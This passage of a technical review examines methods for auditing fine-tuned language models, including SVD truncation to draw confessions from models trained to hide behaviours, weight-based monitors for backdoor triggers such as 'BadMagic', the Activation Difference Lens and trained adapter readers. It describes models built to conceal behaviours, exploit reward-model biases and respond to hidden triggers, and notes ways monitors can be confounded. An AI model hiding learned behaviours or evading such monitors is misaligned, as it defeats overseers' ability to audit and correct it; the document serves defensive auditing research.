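1. Reduce every weight update in each of the 56 adapters to its first component.
2. Add the reduced adapter to the base model and ask it 15 general questions that invite a confession.
3. Give the 15 answers to GPT-5, which makes ten guesses about the hidden behaviour.
4. Have another language model judge whether any of the ten guesses is right.

The researchers ran all this nine times and averaged the results. In one example, they asked the model that favours Anthropic researchers to imagine a private confession box for language models. With the full adapter, it gave a bland answer about hedging too much, but with the truncated adapter, it said it might be overly agreeable with users who claim certain professional affiliations.

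GPT-5 identified the behaviour in 85–98% of cases for document-trained models and 18–38% for transcript-trained ones. In AuditBench's own tests, Claude Haiku 4.5 had ordinary chat access, chose its own questions and averaged 35.5% across all the models. The difference may come partly from using GPT-5 or from the 15 questions. A fairer baseline would give GPT-5 the full adapter's answers to the same questions.

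With ten guesses, an investigator could also match a behaviour by luck. Success was high for broad behaviours, such as deferring to users and encouraging emotional attachment, which an investigator might guess about any chatbot. It was low for behaviours that appear only in special contexts, such as hiding messages in synthetic training data. Scoring each list of guesses against the other 13 behaviours would show how often a list matches by chance, with no new model runs. The nine repeats don't help with this, and they don't increase the number of behaviours tested beyond 14.

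### Whether the first component holds the behaviour

*Interpreting LoRA Adapter Weights* hypothesises that the first component holds the behaviour and the weaker ones hold the training against confession. It calls this speculative and unverified, and says there is no strong theoretical reason for gradient descent to separate the two so neatly.

A small example shows what the hypothesis requires. Let the behaviour have strength 3 and the concealment strength 1:

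```
different inputs:   3  0        same inputs:   3  0
                    0  1                       1  0
```

In the matrix on the left, the behaviour and the concealment have different read directions and different write directions. Truncation keeps the component of strength 3 and removes the one of strength 1, as the hypothesis predicts. In the matrix on the right, the behaviour and the concealment respond to the same input, so there is only one singular component, of strength 3.16, and truncation removes nothing. The second case is plausible for a real model, because a question about PRISM-4's habits could activate both its knowledge of the behaviour and its training to deny it.

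AuditBench allows a direct test because the behaviour and the concealment began as separate adapters. One could measure how much of each adapter lies along the first component of their sum, or remove the concealment adapter completely and ask the same 15 questions. The second test would show how well truncation could do if it undid the concealment perfectly.

The number of training steps gives the hypothesis some support. Both behaviour adapters were trained with the same learning rate and a batch size of 8, so training took 5,000 steps on the 40,000 documents and 750 on the 6,000 transcripts. The document-trained behaviour adapter may therefore be larger and more likely to dominate the first component. If so, the split between the two groups would partly reflect dataset size.

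### Two simpler explanations

Before the training against confession, document-trained models confessed in 59% of answers, compared with 10.5% for transcript-trained models. Even a method that perfectly undid that training would therefore get more confessions from the document-trained models.

Sheshadri and colleagues found that most of the transcript-trained models did not confess reliably even before the training, so the average confession rate of 10.5% probably depends on a few that did. If every model had confessed in 10.5% of its answers, a set of 15 answers would have contained at least one confession 81% of the time. With confessions concentrated in a few models, a success rate of 18–38% would be unsurprising, whatever the shape of the adapters.

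The other explanation is that truncation weakens the whole adapter. Suppose the base model's tendency to answer openly has a score of 2, and the training against confession subtracts 2.2. The total is −0.2, so the model denies everything. At 86% of full strength, the adapter subtracts only 1.9, which brings the total to +0.1. The model then answers openly while keeping 86% of what it learned about its behaviour. This could happen even if the behaviour and the concealment shared every component.

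Adversarial decoding, a second method from Naphade and colleagues, also suggests that the singular components may not be essential for recovering these behaviours. It leaves the weights unchanged and exaggerates the differences between the next-token scores of the fine-tuned model and a reference model. It matched the performance of SVD truncation without separating the adapter's components.

### Norm-matched controls

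Testing whether the first component is special requires comparing it with other changes of the same size. The table uses the update with singular values 6, 3 and 2. Each alternative is rescaled to size 6 and then replaces the truncated update.

| Alternative | Original size | Multiply by | If it works as well as the first component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole update | 7 | 0.86 | Weakening the adapter is enough |
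| Second component | 3 | 2 | The behaviour is not specific to the first component |
| Everything except the first component | 3.6 | 1.66 | The other components also hold the behaviour |
| Random rank-1 matrix | 1 | 6 | The guesses succeed without information from the adapter |

The experiment did not include a uniformly weakened adapter, the second component alone or a random component. The weakened adapter is the most important omission because it is easy to make and would directly test the main rival explanation.

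Without rescaling, the second component might fail only because it is too weak. *Audit Before You Merge* (2026) gives an extreme example in which one adapter had a total norm of 0.02, while the usable ones had norms of at least 1.07. A component's effect also depends on its inputs, so it would help to report how much each version changes the layer's output on ordinary text.

The tests should also measure the behaviour itself, because a truncated model might describe its flattery accurately but no longer flatter users, or still flatter them without being able to describe it. AuditBench's existing automated test of behaviour strength, which uses 50 scenarios per model, could distinguish these cases.

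Another useful control is a model with the same training but no hidden behaviour. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) uses such controls to test a different auditing method, which briefly fine-tunes 3–25% of a model's parameters to bring out a behaviour it already has. For SVD truncation, the control could be an adapter trained on documents about an unremarkable PRISM-4 and then given the same training against confession. If the truncated control also produced confessions of strange habits, a confession would be poor evidence of a hidden behaviour.

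### A model with 52 habits

The researchers also tried truncation on a model that exploits 52 supposed biases in reward models, the systems that score answers during training. For example, it writes whole numbers with a needless decimal place because it has learned that reward models prefer this format. GPT-5's ten guesses included none of the biases when the researchers kept one component of each update, and three when they kept two or three components. GPT-5 suggested that reward models were the common cause only when they kept three.

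These updates had much higher stable ranks than the AuditBench ones, which fits the idea that many habits need many components. But the first component also contains less of the adapter when the stable rank is high. With a stable rank of 5, it would have only 45% of the full adapter's size. Adding components restores both information and strength, and the experiment did not separate the two effects.

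*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta et al., 2025) describes how the public version of this model was made. It is the sum of three rank-256 adapters. The first was trained on documents about the biases, the second on preferences for answers that exploit them, and the third against confession. The third was trained with a learning rate 40 times lower than the first, so it is probably much smaller, though the number of steps matters too. It still reduced confessions to almost zero. A small part of an update can apparently have a large effect on what a model admits, which is a reason not to rank components by size alone.

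### Monitoring the strongest directions

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, use more of the singular directions and leave the model intact. They aim to detect, without access to the training data, when a fine-tuned model receives an input that activates an unusual learned behaviour.

In each layer, they subtract the base weights from the fine-tuned weights for two matrices, the attention output projection and the MLP down projection, and compute the SVD of each difference. From each SVD, they take the 20 strongest write directions. While the model runs, they compute the cosine between each direction and the residual stream at every token, and record the lowest and highest values on ordinary conversations. They then flag any conversation in which a cosine falls outside its recorded range by more than a small margin.

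The expected number of false alarms follows from a simple argument. If a new conversation resembles the previous n − 1, it has a 1/n chance of setting a new maximum for a given direction and a 1/n chance of setting a new minimum. For t ranges, the false-positive rate is therefore at most about

2t/n.

Llama 2 7B has 2,320 ranges, with one for user text and one for assistant text for each of 40 directions in each of 29 monitored layers. After 45,000 conversations, the limit is about 10%. The measured rates were below 1%, partly because of the margin and partly because an unusual conversation often falls outside several ranges at once.

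Zhong and Raghunathan tested the monitor on models that normally refuse harmful requests but comply when a trigger is present. The table gives percentages, and its last column is for ordinary conversations.

| Training method | Trigger | Prompts flagged | Flagged after the answer | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | "BadMagic" | 100 | 100 | 0.36 |
| LoRA | "2024", "BadMagic" and "OpenAI" together | 100 | 100 | 0.38 |
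| LoRA | Any one of those three | 27.3 | 66.7 | 0.24 |
| LoRA | "Current year: 2024" | 100 | 100 | 0.42 |
| LoRA | "Discussing OpenAI" | 97.0 | 100 | 0.20 |
| Full fine-tuning | Various rare words | 93.1–100 | 93.3–100 | 0.56–0.60 |
| Poisoned reinforcement learning | A fixed phrase | 99.7 | 99.8 | 0.70 |

The paper summarises these results as detection rates of 93% to 100%, which leaves out the third row. It attributes the failure in that row to the words "2024" and "OpenAI" being common in the ordinary conversations, so the normal range already included them. A new adapter with three rare triggers raised the rate for prompts to 52.5% and the rate after the answer to only 69.7%, so common words can't be the whole explanation.

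### Detecting a backdoor or an odd word

The monitor might also flag a word like "BadMagic" merely because it is rare. This is worth checking because, in the fully fine-tuned models, the monitor already flagged every prompt with a "BadMagic" trigger at step 100 of training, though the backdoors only began to work at around step 250. The weights may have learned to recognise the trigger before they learned to act on it, in which case the monitor could give early warning. But the word may also have stood out along many directions anyway.

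Zhong and Raghunathan trained matching models with the triggers "BadMagic", "RichDuck" and "FloatWind", so they could settle this by testing each model on the other two words. If the monitor flagged all three equally often, it would be detecting rare words. Monitoring the same number of random directions would be a further control, but they report neither test.

They also tried the strongest singular directions of the fine-tuned weights without subtracting the base weights. On five models with backdoors from poisoned reinforcement learning, these directions detected every trigger in two models and did no better than chance in another, with a false-positive rate of about 10%. So subtracting the base weights clearly helps, but in some models, directions that mostly reflect the base model can also detect the trigger.

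In one of these five models, a single direction cleanly separated prompts with the trigger from those without, whether or not the request was harmful. It was the twelfth-strongest direction in its matrix, so rank-1 truncation would have discarded it.

Zephyr-RMU is a model fine-tuned to produce nonsense when asked about dangerous biology, which lowered its score on a biology test from 63.7% to 31.2%. Removing flagged directions from its activations raised the score to 39.7%, or to 56.2% with a stricter monitor that also flagged 8.5% of ordinary conversations. General knowledge scores hardly changed. This is causal evidence that the directions matter for the suppression, though a comparison with removing random directions at the same tokens would make it stronger.

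### Models with unknown training data

Zhong and Raghunathan also used the method to explore what the public chat models OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B had learned after pretraining. They ran each model on the same million conversations and collected the most extreme ones for every direction. GPT-5.1 then summarised ten conversations from each extreme in at most ten words, and the researchers searched the summaries for keywords.

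Emoji appeared in 26 summaries for Qwen, one for OLMo and two for Llama. In a follow-up test with 50 prompts where emoji would be appropriate, Qwen used them in 50% of its answers, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%. This confirms that Qwen uses emoji the most, but the summaries did not show the large gap between OLMo and Llama.

OLMo's training data are public, which allows a stricter check. Political content made up 3.7% of its supervised fine-tuning examples but appeared in none of the summaries, whereas prompts for the image generator Midjourney made up 0.13% and appeared in three. Zhong and Raghunathan reply that data can be present without changing behaviour much, and they recommend behavioural tests as the main check. That is reasonable, but it also means that a topic's absence from the summaries is weak evidence that it was absent from the training data.

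The summaries also depend on the conversations used to produce them. A backdoor stays invisible if none of the million conversations contains its trigger. A topic common in those conversations could also appear at the extremes of almost any direction, as happened with BERT's neurons and random directions. For each model, between 47% and 67% of the summaries contained "multilingual". Labelling random directions with the same conversations would show whether topics such as Midjourney appear more often than the conversations alone would produce.

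## Reading the fine-tuning subject from activations on unrelated text

Zhong and Raghunathan's summaries of public chat models missed a common topic in OLMo's training data. The training subject is much easier to identify when a model is fine-tuned on only one. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) could usually identify it from activations on the first five tokens of random, unrelated web texts (*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*).

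The traces may be a form of overfitting, because mixing unrelated text into the training data mostly removes them. Researchers often test auditing tools on narrow fine-tunes, so a tool may score well on these tests by naming the subject of the training data without finding what the model learned to do.

### From a difference to words and text

The method, called the Activation Difference Lens, requires the model before and after fine-tuning but none of the training data. It has four steps:

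1. Run both models on the same 10,000 web texts and record the residual stream at the middle layer for each of the first five tokens.
2. Subtract the original model's activation from the fine-tuned model's, and average the difference over all the texts, separately for each token position.
3. Turn each average difference into a list of likely words.
4. Add a multiple of it to the fine-tuned model's activations as a steering vector, and see what the model writes.

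The third step mainly uses a technique called Patchscope. The fine-tuned model gets a prompt that repeats a few words ("man → man", "1135 → 1135", "hello → hello") and ends in a question mark. The average difference replaces the activation at the question mark, and the model's next-token predictions show which words fit the inserted vector. Minder and colleagues used three such prompts and kept only words that ranked high for all three, which filters out words suggested by the prompts. Comparing the vector with the model's output vectors, without running it through the layers in between, worked less well.

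One test model, Gemma 3 1B, was trained on invented documents with false baking advice, such as using butter straight from the freezer and a quarter cup of vanilla extract. Its most likely words included "Culinary", "masterful" and the Korean words for "art" and "science". When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the steered model began a text headed "Science in a Glass: Cake Baking Method".

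Unrelated text works because averaging keeps whatever fine-tuning adds to every input and shrinks what varies between texts. If the constant part has size 1 and the varying part typically has size 20, averaging over 10,000 independent texts leaves the first at 1 and reduces the second to about 0.2. The lens can therefore detect the constant vector that some adapters add to every input, even when that vector is a small part of the total change.

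In models that start every text with the same marker, the activation at the first token is identical for all 10,000 texts. Averaging therefore makes no difference there, and the reading doesn't depend on the text.

The method rescales every average difference to the size of an ordinary activation, so even a weak trace can produce a clear reading. It also uses language models to choose the multiplier. For Patchscope, gpt-5-mini picks the multiplier that gives the largest set of related words, which could make a meaningless vector look more meaningful. This can't explain the main results, though, because models with more varied training data went through the same selection and mostly gave no relevant words.

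### What the lens found in 33 models

Minder and colleagues tested 33 models, built from seven base models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Most were LoRA fine-tunes.

| Trained behaviour | Models | Training data |
|---|---|---|
| Believing a false fact | 20 | Invented documents on one of five subjects |
| Emergent misalignment | 6 | Bad medical, financial or extreme-sports advice |
| Loving cats | 1 | Lists of numbers from a cat-loving teacher |
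| Hiding a secret word | 6 | Guessing games in which the model gives hints |

At the most informative of the five positions, 20% to 80% of the top 20 words were relevant to the training subject, as graded by gpt-5-mini. Without the subtraction, average activations from either model generally gave far fewer relevant words. This baseline also revealed a false positive. Gemma 3 1B, when trained on documents about code comments, seemed to show a strong trace of that subject at the first token. But the original model also gave programming words at that position, so Minder and colleagues left this case out of their summary.

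The cat result is perhaps the most surprising, since the number lists never mention cats. Patchscope gave "cat", "tiger" and "kitty" among its top words for this model, although "cat" had a probability of only 1.2% and a line break had 95%. A preference like this one for cats can depend heavily on the system prompt, so reading activations on web text might reveal a preference that a behavioural test with the wrong prompt would miss. Checking this would require running both tests on the same student.

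### An agent with the readings and an agent without

To avoid relying on their own interpretation, Minder and colleagues gave the readings to an agent based on GPT-5. It received the word lists, along with a steered and an unsteered answer to each of 20 ordinary requests. It could ask both the original and the fine-tuned model a limited number of questions before describing what the fine-tuning was for. A comparison agent could also question the models, but it received only the unsteered answers.

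Another language model, which knew the true objective, graded each description from 1 to 5. The table gives the percentage of the 33 models for which the agent reached a given grade. The GPT-5 results are averages over five runs. The results for GPT-5 Chat, a weaker model that does not reason before it answers, come from a single run.

| Agent | Readings | Questions | Grade 2 or higher | Grade 4 or higher |
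|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Yes | 0 | 82 | 24 |
| GPT-5 | Yes | 5 | 91 | 30 |
| GPT-5 | No | 50 | 39 | 1 |
| GPT-5 Chat | Yes | 0 | 94 | 39 |
| GPT-5 Chat | Yes | 5 | 97 | 60 |
| GPT-5 Chat | No | 50 | 12 | 6 |

GPT-5 identified the broad objective more than twice as often with the readings and five questions as with 50 questions and no readings. The readings also showed a clear benefit in a statistical analysis that included a second agent model and two other graders.

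The paper's abstract adds that the agent was over 30 times better at identifying specific details, which seems to compare the 30% with the 1%. This ratio is sensitive to small changes in the 1%. One model out of 33 is 3%, so the 1% can't be a count of whole models, and success on a single model would have reduced the ratio to ten.

The size of the advantage also depends on which model asks the questions. Replacing GPT-5 Chat with GPT-5 raised the success rate without readings from 12% to 39%, while the agent with readings did slightly worse. The team's first report, a forum post from September 2025, used the weaker agent and so showed a much larger gap. A better interviewer might narrow the gap further. For the guessing games, questions alone already worked very well because the models openly described the game.

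### Chat training, image tasks and full fine-tuning

The traces were much weaker after broader training. Minder and colleagues compared three pretrained models with their official chat versions and found no clear trace of the chat training. This is partly because the instructions for judging the words excluded general chat-like words such as "user", even when the training was for chat. They also found no clear trace in the steering test, which did not depend on that judgment, but they had to use a public chat dataset in place of the unknown training data.

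The tests also included three versions of a Qwen model that can process images, each trained to answer questions about biomedical, food or satellite images. These datasets were more varied than the documents about false facts, and the traces almost disappeared. The agent still did better with the readings alone than with 50 questions and no readings. It lost this advantage when it had both the readings and five questions, because it often started with the right idea and then got sidetracked. It could not send images, so it described imaginary ones to both models and got similar answers.

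A simple question would have worked better than the ones GPT-5 chose. When told "Tell me about this image" with no image attached, the original model usually refused, but the fine-tuned model often described something typical of its training images. The comparison with plain questioning therefore partly tests how well GPT-5 chooses its questions.

The low rank of LoRA does not explain the traces, because full fine-tuning on three of the false facts produced slightly stronger traces in three different models. In the fully fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, the average activation gave words about the subject even without subtraction. The traces also remained readable when the comparison model was the pretrained version from before chat training, so an auditor may not need the exact model that the fine-tuning started from.

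### Testing for overfitting

If every training document is about cakes, a model can lower its loss by shifting its activations towards baking on all text. Nothing in the training data penalises this shift on other subjects. Minder and colleagues tested this explanation by undoing the shift while the model processed text. With P as the projection onto the average difference, they replaced each activation of the fine-tuned model by

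h′ = P h(original) + (I − P) h(fine-tuned).

Suppose the average difference points along the first axis, the original model's activation is (1, 4) and the fine-tuned model's is (3, 5). Replacing the fine-tuned model's first coordinate with the original's gives (1, 5), which undoes the change along the first axis and keeps the change along the second. Unlike the ablations of the misalignment direction, this preserves the original model's component along the direction.

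If the shift is overfitting, removing it should raise the loss on the training documents and lower it on ordinary web text. Both happened in the Qwen and Llama models tested. In Gemma 3 1B, the loss rose on the training documents but also rose slightly on web text. The increase on web text was about as large as with the control directions, probably because fine-tuning had changed this model's activations so much that replacing any part of them was disruptive.

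Each control direction was the difference between the original model's activations at two randomly chosen tokens. These directions make a stricter comparison than random vectors, which may point in directions that the model hardly uses. In the Qwen and Llama models, the control directions had almost no effect on the loss, so the result is good evidence that the shift helps specifically with the training documents.

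### Mixing in unrelated text

The overfitting explanation also predicts that adding unrelated text to the training data weakens the trace. Minder and colleagues kept the 40,000 documents about each of three false facts and added up to 80,000 ordinary web texts. They separately measured the model's belief in each false fact with multiple-choice questions, open questions and a comparison between a true and a false account.

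Adding just one web text for every ten documents substantially reduced the traces. With equal amounts, no agent's average grade was above 2 on any of the models. With twice as much web text as documents, steered text was barely more similar to the training documents than ordinary answers were, though some relevant words remained for Qwen3 1.7B.

The false beliefs persisted better than the traces in Qwen3 1.7B and Gemma 3 1B. In Llama 3.2 1B, the trace disappeared at the lowest proportion of web text, but belief in the false facts also fell noticeably. A weak trace is therefore poor evidence that a model has not learned the behaviour.

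Training Qwen3 1.7B on fewer documents also weakened the traces, but it weakened the beliefs too. This comparison therefore can't show whether the traces weakened because the model overfit less or because it learned less. The mixing experiment is more informative because every model was trained on the same number of documents about the false fact.

It is surprising that so little web text has such a large effect. Suppose the model could only add the same shift c to all text, and the best value was 1 for cake documents and 0 for everything else. With m web texts per document, training would minimise

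(c − 1)² + mc²,

which gives c = 1/(1 + m). One web text for every ten documents would reduce the shift only from 1 to 0.91, and twice as much web text as documents would still leave 0.33. The lens rescales the vector anyway, so all these shifts would look equally clear.

The effect may be much larger because the model learns to apply the shift only when the text is about cakes, which fits both kinds of data better than any constant shift. Alternatively, a constant shift towards baking may remain but be hidden because the web texts also change the model's average activations. The models with the most web text provide some evidence for both explanations. Undoing their average difference raised the loss on the training documents by only about half as much as before, so the shift seems to have weakened without disappearing. It also slightly raised the loss on web text, which suggests that the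 average difference now partly reflects the web text.

A useful control would be to train another copy on the web texts alone and subtract its average difference from that of the mixed model. If words about cakes then reappeared, mixing would have kept this method from detecting the trace but would not have removed it.

Mixing in ordinary conversations as unrelated data also reduced the traces in the emergently misaligned models. Some trace remained, and the agent with readings still did better than the one with 50 questions. The models also remained misaligned, with only slightly lower rates for some kinds of advice. The type of advice (medical, financial or sports) affected misalignment far more than mixing did.

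Minder and colleagues found that removing the average differences from the activations throughout fine-tuning was less effective than changing the data. The traces shrank only modestly, and the agent's grades improved in just one of three models. This makes sense if the subject can shift the activations along many directions.

### Finding the subject without finding the behaviour

The grading rules weaken the 91% success rate as evidence that agents found hidden behaviour. An agent could earn grade 2 on a false-fact model by naming the rough topic, without mentioning anything false. For a model trained on bad medical advice, "medicine" was enough, even though a model trained on good medical advice could have given the same reading.

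The steering results suggest that the average difference often contains the subject and style of the data but not its specific claims. In a reply under the forum post, the team reports that when they added the cake vector to the original model, it wrote scientific-looking documents about cake baking without the false facts. The false advice must therefore depend on other changes from fine-tuning.

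Some readings revealed more than the subject. For three of the six misaligned models, the agent detected harmful training data or odd behaviour without asking any questions. One steered model answered an unrelated request with advice to "Triple the risk". The answers in the financial dataset are as consistently reckless as they are about money, so a constant shift can include both. A particular oven temperature is less likely to affect the average because it appears in only some sentences about cakes.

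A benchmark could separate the ability to name the fine-tuning subject from the ability to describe the learned behaviour by including pairs of models trained on the same subject in the same format, for example one on true baking advice and one on false. A tool that only finds the subject would describe both models the same way. The benchmark should also score the two abilities separately, since a single scale from 1 to 5 combines them.

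Minder and colleagues recommend training such test models on as much unrelated data as possible, mixed in with the fine-tuning data, provided the models still learn the intended behaviour. By this standard, AuditBench's transcript-trained models are probably a more realistic test than its document-trained ones, because the transcript training mixed in ordinary conversations.

The trace gives an auditor real evidence of what data a narrow adapter was trained on. But success on such adapters does not prove that the same tool would find a hidden behaviour in a model with broad training data.

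## Classifiers and language models trained to read adapters

The Activation Difference Lens is a fixed procedure that produces clues for a person or an agent to interpret. Researchers have also trained models to do the interpretation. They fine-tune thousands of adapters on known data, train a second model to predict a property of each adapter, and test it on adapters that were not in its training set. The simplest of these models are classifiers, which choose between given labels, and regressors, which predict a number. Others are language models trained for the harder task of describing an adapter in words.

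Classifiers and language models can both do very well on adapters similar to those they were trained on. However, a classifier may succeed by measuring how strongly an adapter was trained, and a language model may give a plausible description that it could have guessed without the adapter.

### Five ways to give an adapter to a classifier

Putterman and colleagues built three collections of adapters. The first has 3,900 adapters for the image generator Stable Diffusion, each trained on 21 photographs of one celebrity. The second has 2,046 adapters for the same generator, trained on different subsets of ten image classes. The third has 2,000 adapters for the language model Qwen2 1.5B, trained on science questions from random subsets of 19 sources.

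Many pairs of factors give the same update, so a classifier that receives the raw factors has to learn that very different numbers can mean the same thing. Putterman and colleagues compared raw factors with four alternatives. One rotates the factors to match those of a reference adapter as closely as possible. Another keeps only the singular values, and a third uses the whole of ΔW. The last, GL-net, multiplies B and A by learned matrices P and Q before combining them:

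(PB)(AQ) = P(BA)Q.

The right-hand side depends only on BA, so factors with the same product give the same result. P and Q also shrink each update to about 32 × 32 numbers, so the calculation takes little compute.

The table gives results on new adapters. The first four columns show the percentage of predictions that were correct. The last shows R², the share of the variation in models' scores on ARC-Challenge (a test of science questions) that the predictions explain. An R² of 1 is perfect.

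| Input | Facial attributes | Image classes | Number of classes | Text sources | ARC-Challenge score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw factors | 72.4 | 49.6 | 20.9 | 51.6 | 0.107 |
| Rotated factors | 87.2 | 87.8 | 35.2 | 55.0 | 0.965 |
| Singular values | 77.3 | 65.6 | 73.1 | 55.1 | 0.983 |
| Whole update | 89.1 | 88.9 | 31.6 | 62.5 | 0.981 |
| GL-net | 91.3 | 90.4 | 46.8 | 60.5 | 0.987 |

The classifier trained on raw factors probably scored 72.4% by always giving the more common answer, because its error was almost as high on its training adapters as on new ones.

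The singular values contain no directions, so they are a useful baseline for what can be learned from an adapter's strength alone. They are almost enough to predict the ARC-Challenge score, but they give little information about which texts or images an adapter was trained on.

The singular values are also the best input for predicting how many image classes the training data contained. Putterman and colleagues point out that GL-net seems to predict whether each class is present and then count the classes. If it were right about each of ten classes 90.4% of the time, with independent errors in both directions, its count would be right about 46% of the time, close to the measured 46.8%. The singular values must reveal the number in some other way. Every adapter in this collection had the same training settings, so differences in settings can't explain why the singular values work best.

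### W2T and the standard form

W2T, the method from Han and colleagues, computes the SVD of each update and turns each singular component into a token made from its write direction, read direction and singular value. A transformer combines the tokens within each matrix, giving more weight to those with larger singular values. A second transformer then combines the results across matrices.

Han and colleagues tested W2T on three large collections of adapters. They trained 10,177 Stable Diffusion adapters on one celebrity each and another 11,788 on one bird photograph each. They also trained 20,000 adapters for Llama-3.2-3B, each on one short text labelled with the emotions it expressed. The table gives the AUROC, which is the chance that a reader ranks an adapter with a given attribute above one without it, and random guessing gives 50%.

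| Reader | Faces | Birds | Emotions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of three readers of raw factors | 60.7 | 50.4 | 51.8 |
| GL-net | 89.5 | 69.8 | 47.8 |
| W2T | 89.6 | 73.7 | 61.3 |

When Han and colleagues removed the standard form and gave W2T the raw factors as one long list, its scores on faces fell close to those of the other raw-factor readers. This ablation also removed the division into components. A test that made one token from each row of A and the matching column of B would remove only the standard form.

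GL-net also did much better than the raw-factor readers on faces and birds, so the ambiguity of the factors matters there. On emotions, it did no better than chance even though it handles equivalent factors correctly, so something else must make those adapters hard to read. The reason may be that each was trained on only one short text.

Han and colleagues also report that W2T was more accurate than image classifiers for some facial attributes, such as wearing a necklace (96.4% versus 89.0%). They warn that the comparison isn't direct, and the labels are another reason for caution. Each adapter gets the majority label of its 21 photographs, so someone counts as wearing a necklace only if most of the photographs show one. Always answering "no" might therefore score nearly as well as W2T, but they don't report that baseline.

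Han and colleagues split the bird adapters at random, so adapters trained on photographs of the same species could be in both the training and test sets. W2T could then recognise a species and infer its beak shape without finding anything in the weights specific to beaks. Testing W2T only on species left out of its training set would check for this. The celebrity collection avoids the problem because each person has only one adapter.

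### Predicting accuracy from training strength

W2T's best results are in predicting an adapter's score on ARC-Easy, a simpler set of science questions. Its predictions were off by 0.32 percentage points on average and had a correlation of 0.99 with the true scores, compared with 0.93 for GL-net.

All 10,000 adapters in this collection used the same training data but differed in learning rate (0.000005 to 0.0003), number of epochs (one to four) and dropout (the share of activations randomly switched off during training, 0 to 10%). The learning rate multiplied by the number of epochs could therefore vary by a factor of 240. Runs at the low end probably changed the model's weights and score very little. A reader could predict scores well by estimating the size of the update and learning which score usually goes with it.

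Han and colleagues don't report a baseline that uses only the size of the updates or only the settings. The closest available evidence is the singular-value results from Putterman and colleagues, which suggest that such a baseline would be strong. In their collection of language-model adapters, which varied in training data as well as settings, singular values explained 98.3% of the variation in ARC-Challenge scores, compared with 98.7% for GL-net. For the loss on new training-style examples, singular values explained 99.9% of the variation, compared with 99.8% for GL-net.

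A prediction based on update strength can still be useful, for example to quickly discard adapters that barely trained from a collection of thousands with no documentation. But it doesn't show that W2T detects knowledge of science in the weights. An adapter trained with the same settings on shuffled answers could have an update of similar size but a much lower score. If W2T predicted high scores for such adapters, it would be relying on strength.

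Different splits of the collection would test for other shortcuts:

- Training the reader on low learning rates and testing it on high ones would show whether it has only learned what each range of settings looks like.
- Holding out whole seeds matters if several adapters share a starting A, because the reader could otherwise recognise the start.
- Holding out ranks checks whether the reader depends on one adapter size. Putterman and colleagues trained readers on rank-4 face adapters and tested them on ranks from 1 to 32. GL-net mostly kept its accuracy, except at rank 1, but the singular-value reader did not.

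The choice of split can completely change the conclusion, as it did when Kawamoto and colleagues used norms to identify the backbone of CLIP adapters.

### Finding adapters for the same task

Han and colleagues also used the reader trained on ARC-Easy scores to search for adapters by task. Each query was an adapter trained on 1 to 256 examples from one of four datasets. The search ranked 1,296 adapters trained on the full datasets, ideally placing those for the query's task first. The scores below run from 0 to 100 and depend on the top ten results. Random rankings would score about 25 because each task accounts for about a quarter of the collection.

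| Reader | ARC-Challenge | MBPP (code) | BoolQ (yes/no questions) | GSM8K (mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine of raw weights | 39.9 | 24.4 | 45.2 | 33.4 |
| Simple network on raw factors | 35.6 | 75.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GL-net | 77.8 | 81.4 | 0.0 | 16.7 |
| W2T | 99.1 | 88.0 | 50.8 | 25.0 |

W2T had the best average, but its mathematics score is what random rankings would give. The scores of zero are harder to explain, because chance alone should give about 25. Differences in training strength might be the cause. ARC-Challenge and MBPP have much smaller training sets than the other two, so their adapters receive fewer updates per epoch. An adapter trained on a few yes/no questions could be closer in strength to these adapters than to one trained on all of BoolQ.

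W2T must have learned more than strength, since it separates ARC-Challenge from MBPP so well. Repeating the search with the same number of training steps for every adapter would show how much of the remaining pattern comes from strength.

### Training a model to describe its own adapter

A classifier can choose only from labels that someone has listed in advance. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, trained a model to answer in words instead. Their method, Diff Interpretation Tuning, uses a second LoRA adapter as the reader. They add both adapters to the same base model, so each weight matrix becomes

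W = W₀ + ΔW(subject) + ΔW(reader),

and ask the combined model "What topic were you trained on?"

Each training example is a triplet of a fine-tuned model Mᵢ, a question qᵢ and the correct answer yᵢ. Training keeps Mᵢ fixed and adjusts the reader R to minimise

loss = −(1/n) Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | qᵢ, Mᵢ with R),

where n is the number of triplets. The loss is low when the combined model gives the right answer a high probability. One reader serves all the models, so it has to learn a way of getting the answer out of whichever adapter is present.

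In the first experiment, each rank-1 adapter gave the model a hidden interest, such as the NBA or quantum mechanics. The model brought up its interest only when a message began with a code containing three secret digits. Training had penalised any departure from the original model when the code was wrong or missing. Goel and colleagues trained the reader on 4,660 of these adapters and tested it on 100 with new topics. A language model graded the reader's answers from 1 (unrelated) to 5 (nearly identical).

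| Method, on Qwen3-4B | Average grade |
|---|---|
| Asking the adapted model directly | 1.21 |
| Guessing from 20 ordinary questions | 1.38 |
| Guessing from 20 questions that include the code | 4.73 |
| Trained reader, without the code | 4.76 |

The reader did as well without the code as questioning the model did with it. The reader's average grades on four other models were between 4.14 and 4.82. An agent based on GPT-5.1 that could question both the original and adapted models also failed to find the topics without the code, even with 100 questions on Qwen3-4B.

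The reader also worked when the trigger was an invisible character instead of the code, with grades of 4.58 to 4.66. It transferred to adapters of rank up to 64. On fully fine-tuned models, its average grade was 2.75 for Qwen3-4B and 4.58 for Gemma 3 4B. This is further evidence that a method for reading LoRA adapters shouldn't be assumed to work on other kinds of fine-tuning.

When Goel and colleagues trained the reader to report the three-digit code instead of the topic, it got none of 100 right on any of the five models. Guessing would get an average of 0.5 correct out of 500, so the reader seems to have learned nothing about the trigger. They suggest an explanation that is plausible but untested. To report the topic, the reader may only have to set off some version of the behaviour, whereas to report the code it would have to work backwards from whatever detects the code. In a rank-1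 adapter, the first task would mean using the write direction, and the second would mean finding an input that has a large dot product with the read direction.

### Invented details and a failure to transfer

In the second experiment, each rank-8 adapter was trained on 100 invented news stories based on one headline, but not on the headline itself. A new reader had to reconstruct the headline and averaged 4.22 on Qwen3-4B and 4.56 on Gemma 3 4B. A much simpler method, asking the adapted model to write a news story and summarising the result, did nearly as well, with scores of 3.65 and 4.11. However, that request was the exact training prompt, which an outside auditor might not know.

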